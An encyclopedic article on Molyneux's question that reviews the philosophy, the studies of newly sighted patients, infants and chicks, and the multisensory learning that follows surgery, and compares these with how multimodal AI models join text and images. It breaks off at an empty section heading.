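# Transfer of concepts between senses in newly sighted people and in multimodal AI models

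## Molyneux's question, and what "transfer" and "understanding" mean

Molyneux's question is whether a person born blind, who knows a globe and a cube by touch, could tell them apart by sight on first seeing them. The Irish scientist and politician William Molyneux put it to the English philosopher John Locke in a letter of 7 July 1688, and philosophers at first treated it as a thought experiment. Surgeons can give usable sight to some people born blind, and psychologists have since tested what those patients recognise by eye. More recently, computer scientists have run similar tests on AI models that take in both text and images. They train a model on something in text, then check whether it can apply what it learned to pictures.

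### The question and its first answers

Molyneux had a personal reason to think about blindness, since his wife lost her sight in the first year of their marriage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem*, a French extract of Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* prompted his 1688 letter to Locke. Locke separated ideas that come through one sense only, such as colour, from ideas that come through several, such as shape. In Locke's account, a person born blind has no idea of colour. Shape is a harder case because the blind person already has an idea of it from touch. Locke never answered the letter. Molyneux sent a simpler version in March 1693, and Locke printed it in the second edition of the *Essay* the next year.

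Molyneux answered no, because the man has learned how a cube affects his touch but has not learned that what affects his touch in one way must affect his sight in a corresponding way. Locke agreed, but said only that the man would not be able to say "with certainty", "at first sight", which was which, and this qualification later caused trouble.

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley went further in *An Essay towards a new Theory of Vision* (1709). He held that seen and felt shapes differ in kind and share only a name, so the newly sighted man would not understand the question. He argued that if a seen square and a felt square were the same sort of thing, the man should recognize the cube at once by its square faces, and Molyneux and Locke would be wrong.

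The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, in *New Essays on Human Understanding* (1704), answered yes, if someone tells the man that the two things in front of him are a cube and a sphere, and if he is in a state to reason about them. He could then work out which is which, because a cube has eight points that stand out from the rest of its surface and a sphere has none.

These answers conflict less than they seem to. Ehli (2020) points out in *Leibniz and the Molyneux Problem* that Leibniz does not dispute Locke's "no" when Leibniz's own conditions are removed. Locke left it unclear whether the man had to see which object was the cube or could work it out by reasoning, while Leibniz clearly meant the latter.

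The first published report of a real case came from the English surgeon William Cheselden, in *An Account of Some Observations Made by a Young Gentleman* (1728). His patient was a boy of 13 with cataracts. Before surgery, the boy could tell day from night and, in strong light, could distinguish black, white and scarlet, but he could not make out shapes. Cheselden moved the clouded lens of one eye out of the way. At first the boy thought everything he saw was touching his eyes, and he could not tell things apart by their shape or size. He kept forgetting which animal was the cat and which was the dog. Once, ashamed to ask again, he caught the cat, which he knew by feel, looked at her steadily, put her down and said, "So Puss! I shall know you another Time." He took about two months to recognize that pictures represented solid things.

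Berkeley read Cheselden's case as confirmation of his view. Voltaire, Diderot and others thought it ambiguous, some of them because a patient needs time to recover after surgery. That concern is reasonable, but Cheselden also describes no trial with a globe and a cube. His report includes an anecdote about a cat but no test results. Most of the recent discussion focuses on a controlled test from 2011.

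### What counts as transfer

A modality is a channel through which information arrives, such as touch, sight or hearing for people, and text or images for an AI model. People take in text through sight, hearing or touch, but a model receives it as a separate kind of input. "Haptic" means relating to active touch, such as exploring an object by hand. "Newly sighted" describes people who were born blind or nearly blind and later gained usable sight through surgery.

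Cohen and Matthen argue in *What Was Molyneux's Question a Question About?* that Molyneux was asking about general ideas, meaning ideas of a type that can recur. A particular globe may feel cold, dry and about a foot across. The concept of a globe leaves out these details and keeps only what makes something a globe. If what remains belongs to no single sense, it is an amodal representation. Philosophers dispute whether human shape concepts are amodal. Cohen and Matthen add that even a fully shared concept would not settle Molyneux's question. A person might have one concept of a bounded object, apply it easily by touch, and still hesitate by sight, because the two senses have different ways of applying it.

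Cross-modal transfer means using in one modality something learned only in another. Ordinary sighted adults are good at it. *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch* cites studies in which people recognise by one sense shapes they first met through the other, sometimes about as accurately as within a single sense. But those adults have spent decades looking at things while holding them, so their success may rest on a learned mapping, a link between two modalities built through experience once both are available. Immediate transfer happens before any experience that links the two. Molyneux's wording, "before he touch'd them", suggests that he was asking about immediate transfer.

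"Immediate" has more than one meaning here. Ehli borrows a distinction from the philosopher Janet Levin between an identification that involves no inference or association and one that happens at once. The sense just given differs slightly from both, because it depends only on whether the person has had experience linking sight and touch. If a newly sighted woman studies the two objects for an hour without touching anything and reasons her way to the right answer, as Leibniz imagined, the transfer still counts as immediate. If she instead spends a week handling cups and spoons in full view and then names the cube in half a second, a learned mapping could explain her answer. This distinction is hard to apply to hospital patients, because their eyes need days to recover and hardly any of them spend those days without touching things.

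Usage also varies between fields. *Multimodal Grounding for Language Processing* (2018) uses "cross-modal transfer" to cover tasks such as finding a photograph from a typed description. A system that succeeds at such a task may have learned the content in both modalities.

The size of a failure can be put as a number. The transfer gap is accuracy within the modality of learning minus accuracy in the other modality, on the same material. Take some invented figures. A patient feels an object, then has to pick it out from a pair. By touch she is right 95% of the time, and by sight, with the same pairs, 55%:

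95% − 55% = 40 percentage points

Guessing between two objects gives 50%, so by sight she is barely above chance, but we can't tell why from the subtraction. If she also fails to match an object she has seen to the same object seen again, her eyesight may be the problem, so a good test includes a sight-to-sight condition. A small gap can also mislead. A model that gets 52% of two-choice questions right in text and 51% right with images has a gap of one point, but it has learned almost nothing in either format.

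### What "understanding" can mean

A physicist who has been blind from birth and works on optics could calculate how far a prism bends red and blue light, and could find the mistake in a student's lens design. She would have inferential understanding of colour, which means knowing how the concept relates to others and reasoning correctly with it.

Now surgeons give her sight, and a colleague lays a red card beside a green one. If she can say which is red, she has recognitional understanding, the ability to pick out an instance when it is presented to a sense. Experiential understanding is knowing what it is like to perceive or feel something, such as what red looks like. However good her equations were, she had no experience of red to draw on before the operation. Leibniz mentions a man born blind who appeared to follow lessons in optics well but, when asked what he believed light was, supposed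 it must be something pleasant, like sugar.

A finding about one of these may not hold for the others. The physicist's publications don't show whether she would pick the red card. The twelfth-century Andalusian philosopher ibn Tufail imagined a blind man who gains his sight and finds that the colours match what people had told him. Cohen and Matthen allow that the man might even be able to identify colours this way, if someone had told him that red is dark and warm and green is bright and cool. An English translator objected in 1708 that nobody can give a man born blind the least notion of colours (footnote reproduced in Degenaar and Lokhorst 2017, *Notes to Molyneux's Problem*). Both could be right, because the descriptions might be enough to sort the cards without conveying anything about how red looks.

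A person can also have a visual experience of something without recognising it. Cheselden's boy saw the cat but still could not tell her from the dog. Most sighted people can recognise red and know how it looks without being able to calculate the path of a ray through a prism.

The same division applies to affective concepts, which are concepts of felt states such as fear, pain or disgust. A doctor born unable to feel pain could know its causes and treatments thoroughly, and learn to spot it in a patient's face, without knowing what it is like to be in pain.

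### How AI models combine text and images

A model turns both text and images into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Its representation of something is the vector, or set of vectors, that the network computes for it. For text, the network gives each word or piece of a word a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. It handles images similarly. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, for example, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained models on pictures 224 pixels square, cut into patches 14 pixels square. Each picture therefore had 256 patches, in 16 rows of 16, and each patch entered the model as one vector. Comparing vectors is useful because inputs that the network treats alike tend to end up with similar ones, even though no single number in a vector has to mean anything by itself.

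In one common design, engineers train two networks separately and then join them. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors. A language model, trained on text, uses its own vectors, which usually differ in length and in how they represent information. A projector, a small trained network, converts the encoder's output into inputs the language model can use. The simplest projector multiplies each image vector by a table of learned weights. The open model LLaVA, first released in 2023, has this design. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, describe the language model in such systems as "blind" to raw sensory signals, because it receives only what the encoder and projector pass on.

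An encoder described as "trained separately" may still have learned from language. Many encoders learn from paired data, which are training examples that present the same thing in two modalities, such as a photograph with its caption. A typical procedure adjusts the encoder until a picture's vector lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. According to Brown and colleagues, SigLIP 2, a widely used encoder, was trained on 40 billion image–text samples. Paired data give a model the kind of experience from which it can learn a mapping between modalities.

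The other design feeds pieces of text and pieces of image into a single network, and training on either adjusts the same weights. Meta's Chameleon (2024) is an early example. Some models fall between the two designs. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, keeps an image encoder but trains it from scratch together with the rest of the model. Researchers label these designs inconsistently. An and colleagues call LLaVA's design "late fusion", while *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) calls it "early fusion", so describing how a model was built is safer than relying on the label.

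Brown and colleagues compared designs by training every part from scratch on the same pool of data with the same total computation. An encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as one trained beforehand. Models with no encoder did worse at answering questions about images, even when the researchers enlarged the shared network to make up for the missing parameters. Models did better when they had some parameters that only visual input uses, and these could be inside the shared network.

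Timing also mattered. Training on text alone for the first 25–75% of the run lowered scores on visual questions, even though the total number of image–text examples stayed the same. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports stronger visual learning when images are introduced early. The result brings to mind a sensitive period, a span of development in which experience has a stronger or more lasting effect than it does later.

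Models also differ in their output. A vision-language model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (2025), takes images and text as input and answers in text. A unified multimodal model, such as DeepSeek's Janus-Pro (2025), is trained both to understand and to generate images and text. The type of output is independent of how deeply a model merges its modalities, so these category names are a poor guide to how a given model learned to connect words with pictures.

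### The parallel

The newly sighted patient and the model both learn through one channel and are tested through another. The patient must find by sight a cube known from touch, and the model must deal with a picture of something it has read about. *If you can describe it, they can see it* (2024), an AI paper on teaching models new visual concepts from written descriptions, starts from Molyneux's riddle, but its model already has some visual knowledge before it receives the description.

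## Whether newly sighted people recognise by sight what they knew by touch

In 2011, Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues published a controlled test of five patients who had just gained sight in *Nature Neuroscience*. The patients could not reliably pick out by eye a shape they had just felt, and the researchers concluded that "the answer to Molyneux's question is likely negative". Critics mostly accept the measurement but doubt that the patients could see well enough for it to answer Molyneux's question.

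### The 2011 test

The five patients came from Project Prakash, a programme that treats children with curable blindness and studies how their sight develops. Such patients are extremely rare in western countries, where doctors find and treat most cases in infancy. Four were boys aged 8, 12, 14 and 17, born with dense cataracts in both eyes. The fifth was a girl of 16 with clouded corneas. Before treatment, all five could tell light from dark, and two could also tell where a bright light came from, but none could tell one shape from another. Surgeons gave the boys artificial lenses and the girl a corneal transplant.

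The finest detail the newly sighted patients could resolve at close range spanned 0.24 to 0.54 degrees of the visual field, compared with about a sixtieth of a degree for a healthy adult eye. Held and colleagues therefore chose objects large enough for the patients to see. They showed 20 pairs of solid shapes from a children's building set against plain white from 30 centimetres away. The shapes covered 6 to 20 degrees, or about 3 to 11 centimetres at that distance, so even the smallest was 11 times as wide as the finest detail that the patient with the weakest sight could make out.

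In each trial, the researchers presented a sample shape, then presented the same shape again alongside a different one, and the patient had to say which of the two matched the sample. Patients did this by touch alone in one condition and by sight alone in another. In the most important condition, they felt the sample and then looked at the two choices. All the trials took place within 48 hours of the operation on the first eye. The patients may have had a few hours of looking and touching by then, but that could only have helped them, so it doesn't weaken a finding of failure.

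On average they scored 98% from touch to touch, 92% from sight to sight and 58% from touch to sight, where guessing gives 50%. The transfer gap is therefore

98% − 58% = 40 percentage points

The sight-to-sight score makes poor eyesight a less obvious explanation.

Held and colleagues later retested three of the five patients. They used new shapes of a similar kind, so that nobody could succeed by remembering a particular object, and gave no training between the tests. The average touch-to-sight score rose to about 80%. Two of the patients took the second test five and seven days after the first, and the third took it about 20 weeks after (14 November 2008 to 3 April 2009). Accounts of the study often say that the improvement took days, which fits only the first two patients. The paper's statement that performance improved "in as little as 5 d" is accurate but describes the fastest case.

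### What five patients and twenty pairs can show

According to the paper, each pair came up once in each condition. If every patient completed all 20 pairs, one who guessed every time would get 14 or more right in about 6% of sessions and 15 or more in about 2%, so a patient needed 15 correct answers to beat chance at the usual 5% level. The reported p-value was above 0.25 for every touch-to-sight session, which with 20 trials means that no patient got more than 13 right.

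A session of 20 trials often misses a real but imperfect ability. A patient who truly chooses correctly 70% of the time would reach 15 correct answers in only 42% of sessions, and a patient with a true rate of 65% would do so in 25%. Both would usually be recorded as performing at chance.

Pooling the patients helps a little. An average of 58% over five sessions of 20 makes 58 correct out of 100. Writing X for the number a guesser would get right,

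P(X ≥ 58) ≈ 0.067, and doubling this for a two-sided test gives p ≈ 0.13

The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 48% to 68%. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because pooling treats the 100 answers as if they came from one person, when the five patients will have differed from one another.

The patients were significantly less accurate from touch to sight than from sight to sight (p < 0.004) or touch to touch (p < 0.001), and the data rule out touch-to-sight accuracy close to the 92% they achieved by sight alone. The data do not rule out a weak ability to transfer, perhaps enough to be right two times in three. Locke's answer allows for this because it concerns only what the man could say "with certainty".

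By the same arithmetic, the retest results look solid. Each of the three patients had a p-value below 0.015, which requires at least 16 correct answers out of 20. So the improvement is real, but the evidence that it can happen within a week comes from two people.

The patients were also in roughly the position Leibniz described. They knew that one of the two objects in front of them was the one they had felt, and they were free to reason about corners and edges. They still scored near chance. If they could see the shapes properly, this result is evidence against Leibniz's "yes" as well as for Locke's "no", at least for objects of this complexity.

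### Could the patients see the shapes?

The American philosopher John Schwenkler thinks the patients probably could not see the objects' shapes, at least in the way the test required. Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, argued that the sight-to-sight condition was too easy. A patient can match a seen object with the same object seen again from the same side by its outline, its shadows or the look of one part, without seeing it as a solid thing. Touch gives no information about shadows and takes in several sides of the object at once. To match a felt object with a seen one, the patient needs a representation of its shape that does not depend on viewing position.

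A later chapter, Schwenkler's *Molyneux’s Question Within and Across the Senses*, illustrates the point with an imagined creature that recognises the letter ß in any colour, at any size and anywhere on the page, but takes a rotated ß for a different shape. The creature uses only sight, so its mistake cannot come from a failure to link two senses. If newly sighted patients see objects this way, they would fail to recognise by sight what they knew by touch, even if the two senses shared a common code for shape.

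There is some direct evidence that newly sighted people have difficulty seeing the faces of a solid as parts of one object. Schwenkler's *Do things look the way they feel?* cites an earlier Project Prakash study of three patients who had gained sight between two weeks and three months before. When shown pictures of cubes and pyramids with shaded faces, they reported each face as a separate object. In photographs of everyday things, they pointed to patches of different colour or brightness as separate objects. These patients had been seeing for longer than Held's and still had this difficulty.

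But those were pictures, and Held's patients looked at real objects. Schwenkler overstates a little when he describes the patients as seeing each object from a single angle. According to the study's supplementary material, which he quotes, they could "adjust their distance or viewpoint" while seated. Nobody recorded how much they moved. A patient who leaned from side to side would have got some of the depth information that a picture lacks.

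Held and colleagues had also considered whether the patients improved because they quickly learned to see in three dimensions, which would have made it easier to compare what they saw with what they felt. They thought this unlikely because the earlier Prakash work suggested that such learning takes many months. They proposed instead that the patients had learned to link flat features, such as corners, edges and curved segments, that both the eye and the hand can detect.

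This argument is also a problem for Schwenkler, though the authors did not aim it at him. If the patients could match by flat features a week after surgery, and could already see those features on the second day, then what they lacked on the second day was the link between the senses, and they did not need good three-dimensional vision to match. Schwenkler replies briefly that the authors may be right about the cause of the improvement, but that the evidence they rely on undermines their reading of the first test.

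The published scores cannot settle this. The flat-features account depends on the assumption that little else about the patients' sight improved in a week when their eyes were still healing and they were first practising looking at things. Schwenkler's account needs an explanation for how two patients passed so soon, if three-dimensional vision takes months. Held and colleagues list as an open question whether patients with three-dimensional vision from the start would have shown immediate transfer.

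### Designing a better test

As a simple remedy, Schwenkler suggests making the sight-to-sight condition harder by showing the objects from a range of angles. If a patient could match a seen object to the same object rotated a quarter turn, but still could not match a touched object to a seen one, weak shape vision would not explain the failure.

Schwenkler also suggests putting the objects on a rotating platform. A patient known as MM, who could see in early childhood, described a still drawing of a wire-frame cube as "a square with lines" five months after surgery. When the researchers simulated motion in depth, he immediately saw a cube. Finally, Schwenkler proposes using easier shapes, either Molyneux's own cube and sphere or flat figures.

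The philosopher Kevin Connolly accepts testing with flat figures but not with moving objects. His *How to Test Molyneux's Question Empirically* (2013) argues that moving the objects helps only if newly sighted people can already use depth cues, which is doubtful. Cheng (2015), in *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically*, shares this doubt and adds that motion is one of at least 13 cues the visual system uses for depth, so it is unclear why a test should rely on motion in particular. MM's experience is some evidence for favouring motion, but he could see early in life, so he is an imperfect guide to people who never could.

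The obvious way to let someone feel a flat shape is a raised-line drawing, in which the outline stands up from the page, but such drawings are hard to recognise by touch. Schwenkler's later chapter cites a finding that people can trace one for several minutes without working out what it shows. Connolly replies that most of this research used pictures of complicated objects, and that a test of Molyneux's question needs only a few simple shapes. Cheng answers that blind children make many mistakes even with simple shapes. They have handled fewer kinds of things than sighted children have seen, and for many of them it is not obvious that a shape must have an unbroken outline. Cheng thinks training before surgery could fix this, but it would have to be fairly extensive, and the children would need it before anyone could be sure their operations would succeed.

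Very simple shapes are also a problem because a patient could tell a square from a circle just by noticing corners, without perceiving either shape as a whole. Schwenkler now holds that the objects must be complex enough to require real shape perception but simple enough for someone who gained sight two days earlier to perceive. He doubts that any single experiment will satisfy philosophers.

A test with easy shapes would also make success harder to interpret, because shapes that are easier to see are easier to match by reasoning. Clarke (2016), in *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, points out that a patient might feel a shape with many edges and then choose whichever object looks busier. With a square and a circle, she would only need to notice that four features in view fit the felt square better than the felt circle. The worry has some basis in what patients report. Two years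 after his operation, MM said of his efforts to recognise things, "What is the same is that I am still guessing." Clarke suggests looking at how quickly patients respond, since perceptual recognition is usually fast and reasoning is slower.

A patient who identifies a square by counting its corners still shows immediate transfer, because everything she knows about the shape came from touch. But her success would not answer Clarke's question, which is whether sight and touch present space in a common way, so that a square looks familiar to someone who has only felt one.

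### Children who matched touch to sight within days

One child seems to have started matching touch with sight about two days after she first saw. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Integration of Tactile and Visual Information by a Newly Sighted Child*, filmed a young Tibetan girl from just after surgeons removed dense cataracts, present since birth, from both her eyes. She was reaching for objects accurately 24 minutes after first seeing.

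Recognition took longer. About 32 hours after first sight, she could recognise by sight an object that she had seen and held at the same time. She could not yet recognise an object by sight when she had only seen it, or by touch when she had only felt it. The following day, the third, she could do both, and she also recognised by sight an object that she had held without seeing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two senses are "prearranged to immediately become calibrated to one another".

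This girl could do the cross-modal task as soon as she could do the single-sense tasks, whereas the patients in the 2011 study could match within each sense well before they could match across senses.

Her failures on the second day, however, are weak evidence about transfer, because she could not yet do the task within one sense. The child had relied on touch all her life but could not recognise by touch something she had just felt, so she may not have understood the task or been able to keep her attention on it. By the time she succeeded on day three, she had spent two days looking at things and holding them, partly during the experiments, so her success could have come from a mapping between sight and touch that she learned very quickly.

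The same holds for two boys in Ethiopia. In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023) tested them four and five days after surgery for cataracts in both eyes, reportedly present since birth. Each boy felt a wooden block inside an opaque bag and pointed to the matching shape on a table or a screen. Both got 9 out of 10, which is unlikely to be luck even with so few trials (p ≈ 0.02 for each boy).

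Both boys also failed two tests of binocular vision, which requires combining the images from the two eyes. Maimon and colleagues take this to mean that the boys could match shapes by touch and sight without being able to represent three dimensions visually. If so, the result supports Held's flat-features account and weakens Schwenkler's objection. But the tests show only that the boys lacked one source of depth information. People with one working eye still perceive depth from shading, overlap and movement, and both boys were susceptible to some illusions that depend on such cues.

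There are other reasons for caution. The medical histories were incomplete and came from parents. One of the two boys had an acuity of 6/6 in one eye five days after surgery, which is normal sight and far better than any of Held's patients had, so he may have seen more before surgery than his history suggests. A third boy, born with a cataract in one eye only, got 6 out of 10 trials right. His other eye also measured 6/6, and he had presumably been using it alongside his hands for 14 years. Since a boy with that much experience can score 60%, ten trials are too few to rank the participants.

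All these patients fit a single timetable: they mostly fail in the first two days and can succeed from about the third day to the seventh. Chen and colleagues and Maimon and colleagues treat this speed as a sign that connections between the senses already exist and only need calibrating. Held and colleagues describe a learned mapping, but they too suggest that the necessary nerve pathways may already exist. Speed alone does not show whether the connections existed beforehand. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had nearly 50 hours by the end of the fourth day to watch her own hands on cups, bedding and other people. That may be enough if she only has to learn that a felt corner goes with a seen corner and a felt curve with a seen curve, and such a rule would also work for shapes she had never met. None of the successes came at first sight, which is the situation Molyneux's question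 is about.

### Newborn babies

Researchers can also test for transfer before learning in babies, without waiting for an operation. In 1979 Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton gave one-month-olds a dummy to suck for 90 seconds without letting them see it. The dummy was either a smooth ball or a ball with small knobs. The babies then saw large versions of both, side by side. In two experiments with 32 babies each, they spent 71.8% and 67.1% of their looking time on the shape they had sucked. The study became the standard evidence that shape perception is amodal from birth.

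The finding that babies recognise by sight a ball they have sucked has not held up well. Maurer, Stager and Mondloch (1999), in *Cross-Modal Transfer of Shape is Difficult to Demonstrate in One-Month-Olds*, noticed two gaps in the original design. It had no comparison group of babies who had sucked nothing, so nobody knew which ball babies prefer to look at anyway. Babies also tend to favour one side, and each baby saw the matching ball on one side only. With 16 babies in a group, the matching ball could easily have been on the favoured side more than half the time.

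Maurer and colleagues first tested 48 babies using a procedure that fixed both problems. One group sucked the knobbly ball, one the smooth ball and one nothing, and every baby then saw the pair twice, with the sides swapped the second time. All three groups tended to look longer at the knobbly ball, and what they had sucked made no significant difference. One group showed an effect on the first trial, but it did not reappear in 16 more babies with less side bias. The researchers then copied the 1979 procedure exactly with another 32 babies and found no transfer. Two other teams had already failed to find it in babies of that age.

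Kaye and Bower's *Learning and Intermodal Transfer of Information in Newborns* (1994) reported that babies only 12 hours old could match what they saw to what they had felt in their mouths. The baby's sucking controlled how long each picture stayed on the screen, and the researchers inferred looking from sucking instead of measuring it directly. Maurer and colleagues point out that babies often suck less when they are looking hard at something, so long sucking may mean that the baby was looking away.

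The better evidence comes from studies of touch by hand. In 2003 Arlette Streri and Edouard Gentaz tested 24 newborns with an average age of 62 hours. Twelve held an object they could not see, then saw it next to a new one for 60 seconds, and looked longer at the new one. The other 12, a comparison group of the kind the 1979 study lacked, had held nothing and looked at both objects equally. Streri and Gentaz (2004), in *Cross-modal recognition of shape from hand to eyes*, reported that newborns again recognised by sight a shape they had held, but this result came from the same two researchers, and groups of 12 are small.

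The studies also found effects in opposite directions. Meltzoff and Borton's babies looked longer at the familiar shape, and Streri and Gentaz's looked longer at the new one. Both results can reasonably be explained, since a baby may keep looking at something it is still working out and lose interest in something it knows. But counting either result as transfer makes a false positive more likely.

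A three-day-old has had little opportunity to see her own hand around an object, so a reliable result at that age would be the closest thing in humans to transfer without experience linking the two senses. However, looking times would show only that something about the object carried over from hand to eye, which could be its texture or the number of its bumps. They would not establish that the baby recognised the shape as the one she had held. Schwenkler therefore prefers testing older patients, who can say or point to what they recognise.

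### Chicks hatched in the dark

Chicks can walk and see well within hours of hatching, and a day or so of darkness does not harm their eyes. Testing them avoids the problem, present in every study of human patients, that the subjects have been blind for years and still see poorly after gaining sight. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) tested chicks that could not have had any earlier experience linking touch and sight.

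The researchers hatched chicks in complete darkness, each in its own box with two wooden cubes. Some chicks had smooth cubes. Others had cubes with metal bolts sticking out of the sides by a centimetre. Young chicks become attached to whatever they spend their first hours with, and infrared film of a separate group showed that they spent about 59% of their time touching the cubes. After at least 24 hours the researchers put each chick in a lit arena for six minutes, the first time it had seen anything. A smooth cube and a bumpy cube turned slowly in two corners, behind mesh so that the chick could not touch them. (Rotating the objects is also what Schwenkler had proposed for human patients.)

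Of 103 chicks, 72 approached one of the cubes. Those raised with smooth cubes spent 61% of their choosing time near the smooth one, compared with 45% for those raised with bumpy cubes (p = 0.004). The difference was present in the first minute. Earlier experiments also found transfer between senses in bumblebees and a weakly electric fish, but those animals, unlike the chicks, had used both senses together before the test, so they might have learned the link.

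This is the cleanest evidence for immediate transfer in any animal discussed here, and it contradicts the view that every link between touch and sight must come from experience. The effect comes mostly from the chicks raised with smooth cubes. The other group's 45% is only slightly more than one standard error below 50%, so on its own it does not show a preference for bumpy cubes. It is also less clear what the chicks transferred, because both objects were cubes and differed in their bumps. The chicks could have transferred something as general as how plain or busy a surface is, which is the kind of shortcut that worries Schwenkler and Clarke in tests with people. Testing a smooth cube against a smooth ball of the same size would be closer to Molyneux's question.

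## What the newly sighted learn later, and what early blindness leaves changed

Within a week of gaining sight, some patients can match a shape they have felt to one they see. Other links between the senses take months to form, and a few may never form in the usual way. Researchers have tested whether patients combine a seen size with a felt size, whether they notice that a flash and a sound happened at the same time, and whether they place a touch on the hand in the space they see. Each of these abilities depends on a learned mapping, but the abilities recover differently, so success on one test does not reliably predict success on the others.

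### Combining a seen size with a felt size

A person who looks at a block while holding it has two estimates of its size, and neither is exact. She gets the most precise answer by averaging them, with each sense counting in proportion to its reliability. Reliability here means one divided by the variance, which is the square of the estimate's typical error (its standard deviation, σ). For vision (V) and haptic touch (H):

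weight of vision = (1/σ_V²) ÷ (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_H²)

The weight of touch is whatever remains out of 1. Suppose a patient's typical error is 3 mm by touch and 6 mm by sight. The reliabilities are 1/9 and 1/36, so touch gets a weight of 0.8 and sight 0.2. If a cube feels 60 mm wide and looks 65 mm wide, the best estimate is

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 65 = 61 mm

The combined variance is the product of the two variances divided by their sum. Here that is (9 × 36) ÷ 45 = 7.2, which gives a typical error of about 2.7 mm, only slightly better than the 3 mm of touch alone. Combining two equally reliable senses would cut the error by 29%, but newly sighted people usually judge size less precisely by sight than by touch, so researchers are looking for a small gain.

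Sighted children do not combine sight and touch well until they are about eight to ten. Senna, Andres and colleagues (2021), in *Development of multisensory integration following prolonged early-onset visual deprivation*, tested whether people who gain sight years after birth can learn to do so. They first tested 16 Ethiopian patients aged 8 to 20, who had had surgery between three days and ten years earlier. Each patient held a plastic block 2 cm high between finger and thumb while looking at it through a lens that made it appear about 3.5 cm high, then picked the matching height from a row of ten blocks, by sight or by touch. The choices fell between the felt height and the seen height, so both senses contributed. Vision had an average weight of 0.34. In four patients who could do the visual task before surgery, its weight was close to zero.

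Seven patients took the test twice, about a month after surgery and again four months later. They gave vision more weight the second time, and that weight no longer differed significantly from the weight sighted people gave it. Poor eyesight alone does not explain why patients relied on vision so little. Sixteen sighted people, looking through layers of foil that blurred their vision to the patients' level, still gave it more weight than the patients did.

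A patient can use both senses without weighting them well. In the second experiment, 23 patients judged by sight, by touch, and with both together which of two cubes was larger. On the first test, the group was no more precise with both senses than with touch alone, and was less precise than the formula predicts. Five patients repeated the test. Their precision fell short of the prediction a few days after surgery, but no longer differed significantly from it at four months and a year.

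The evidence that newly sighted people learn to combine the senses near-optimally within months comes from five people, and a real shortfall could easily go undetected in so small a group. Across all 23 patients, the estimated rate of improvement with time since surgery was not clearly different from zero. The effect of age is also unclear. Older patients came closer to ideal precision in the second experiment, but in the first they tended to combine the senses less (p = 0.053). If years of blindness steadily reduced the capacity to learn this, older patients should have done worse in both.

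### Matching sounds to shapes

Shown a round shape and a spiky one and told that one is called "bouba" and the other "kiki", most people call the round one bouba. Toddlers do too, so some researchers think the link is inborn. Piller, Senna and Ernst (2023), in *Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion*, gave the test to 23 people who had gained sight years after birth. Of those who had been seeing for less than six months, 58% made the usual choice, compared with 91% of those who had been seeing for longer and 93% of sighted people.

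With 23 patients, those percentages work out to 7 of 12 and 10 of 11. Each patient chose only once, and the two groups were different people. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so the data are consistent with gradual recovery but don't establish it. Piller and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. The illusion appeared in 60% of patients before six months and 91% after.

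Sourav, Kekunnaya and colleagues (2019), in *A Protracted Sensitive Period Regulates the Development of Cross-Modal Sound–Shape Associations*, found that 30 people born with cataracts, which surgeons later removed, did not reliably match sounds to shapes. Their statistical model implies that about 55% made the usual match by sight, against 87% of sighted people. Another 24 people, whose cataracts had developed during childhood, also performed near chance. But 12 people who had gone blind after the age of 12 made the usual matches by touch, including one who had been blind for 39 years. The researchers concluded that the association needs good vision over a long sensitive period before the age of 12 and lasts once a person has it.

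Piller's group suggests that its solid black shapes, with deep spikes, were easier to see than the outline drawings in the 2019 study. Visibility cannot explain the whole difference, because Sourav's group asked its patients to copy part of the drawings to check that they could see them, and the patients also failed with objects they felt inside a bag. The sensitive-period account has a difficulty too. If early sight were decisive, Sourav's patients should have done better than Piller's, since they had surgery at just under five years old on average and Piller's at nearly ten. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since the difference between 10 right out of 11 and 55% of 30 has a p-value of about 0.06.

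### Judging whether two events happened together

Even a few months without vision in infancy can have a lasting effect on how people judge the timing of sights and sounds. Chen, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Early Binocular Input Is Critical for Development of Audiovisual but Not Visuotactile Simultaneity Perception*, tested 14 people born with dense cataracts in both eyes and 15 born with a dense cataract in one eye. Surgeons had operated after an average of 4.4 months of deprivation, much sooner than for the patients described so far. All participants were at least 11 when tested and had been able to see for at least ten years.

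Participants saw a flash and either heard a beep or felt a tap on the finger, then said whether the two came at the same time. Both groups of patients accepted a flash and a beep as simultaneous across a wider range of delays than sighted people did. For those born with cataracts in both eyes, the range was wider only when the flash came first, a pattern that does not appear at any stage of normal development. Both groups performed normally with a flash and a tap. The flash was the same in both tasks, so weak eyesight does not explain the difference.

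The researchers propose that whichever sense is more accurate for a given judgement calibrates the other. Touch can accurately time a nearby event because a tap happens on the skin. Sound from ten metres away arrives about 30 milliseconds after the light, and a person needs to see distance well to learn to allow for that delay. Many of the patients had poor depth vision. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the researchers also suggest that people born with cataracts in both eyes may instead pay more attention to sound and so process it faster.

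After surgery, people can combine some sights and sounds normally, even when their brains process them unusually. Sourav, Kekunnaya and colleagues (2024), in *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery*, recorded brain activity in 14 people at least three years after surgery for cataracts present from birth. When a sound accompanied a visual pattern, it suppressed the visual cortex's earliest response, within a tenth of a second. This did not happen in sighted people or in people whose cataracts had developed later. Yet all the groups reacted faster to a pattern with a sound than to a pattern alone. Normal performance on a task is therefore weak evidence of normal brain processing.

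### Placing a touch in the space one sees

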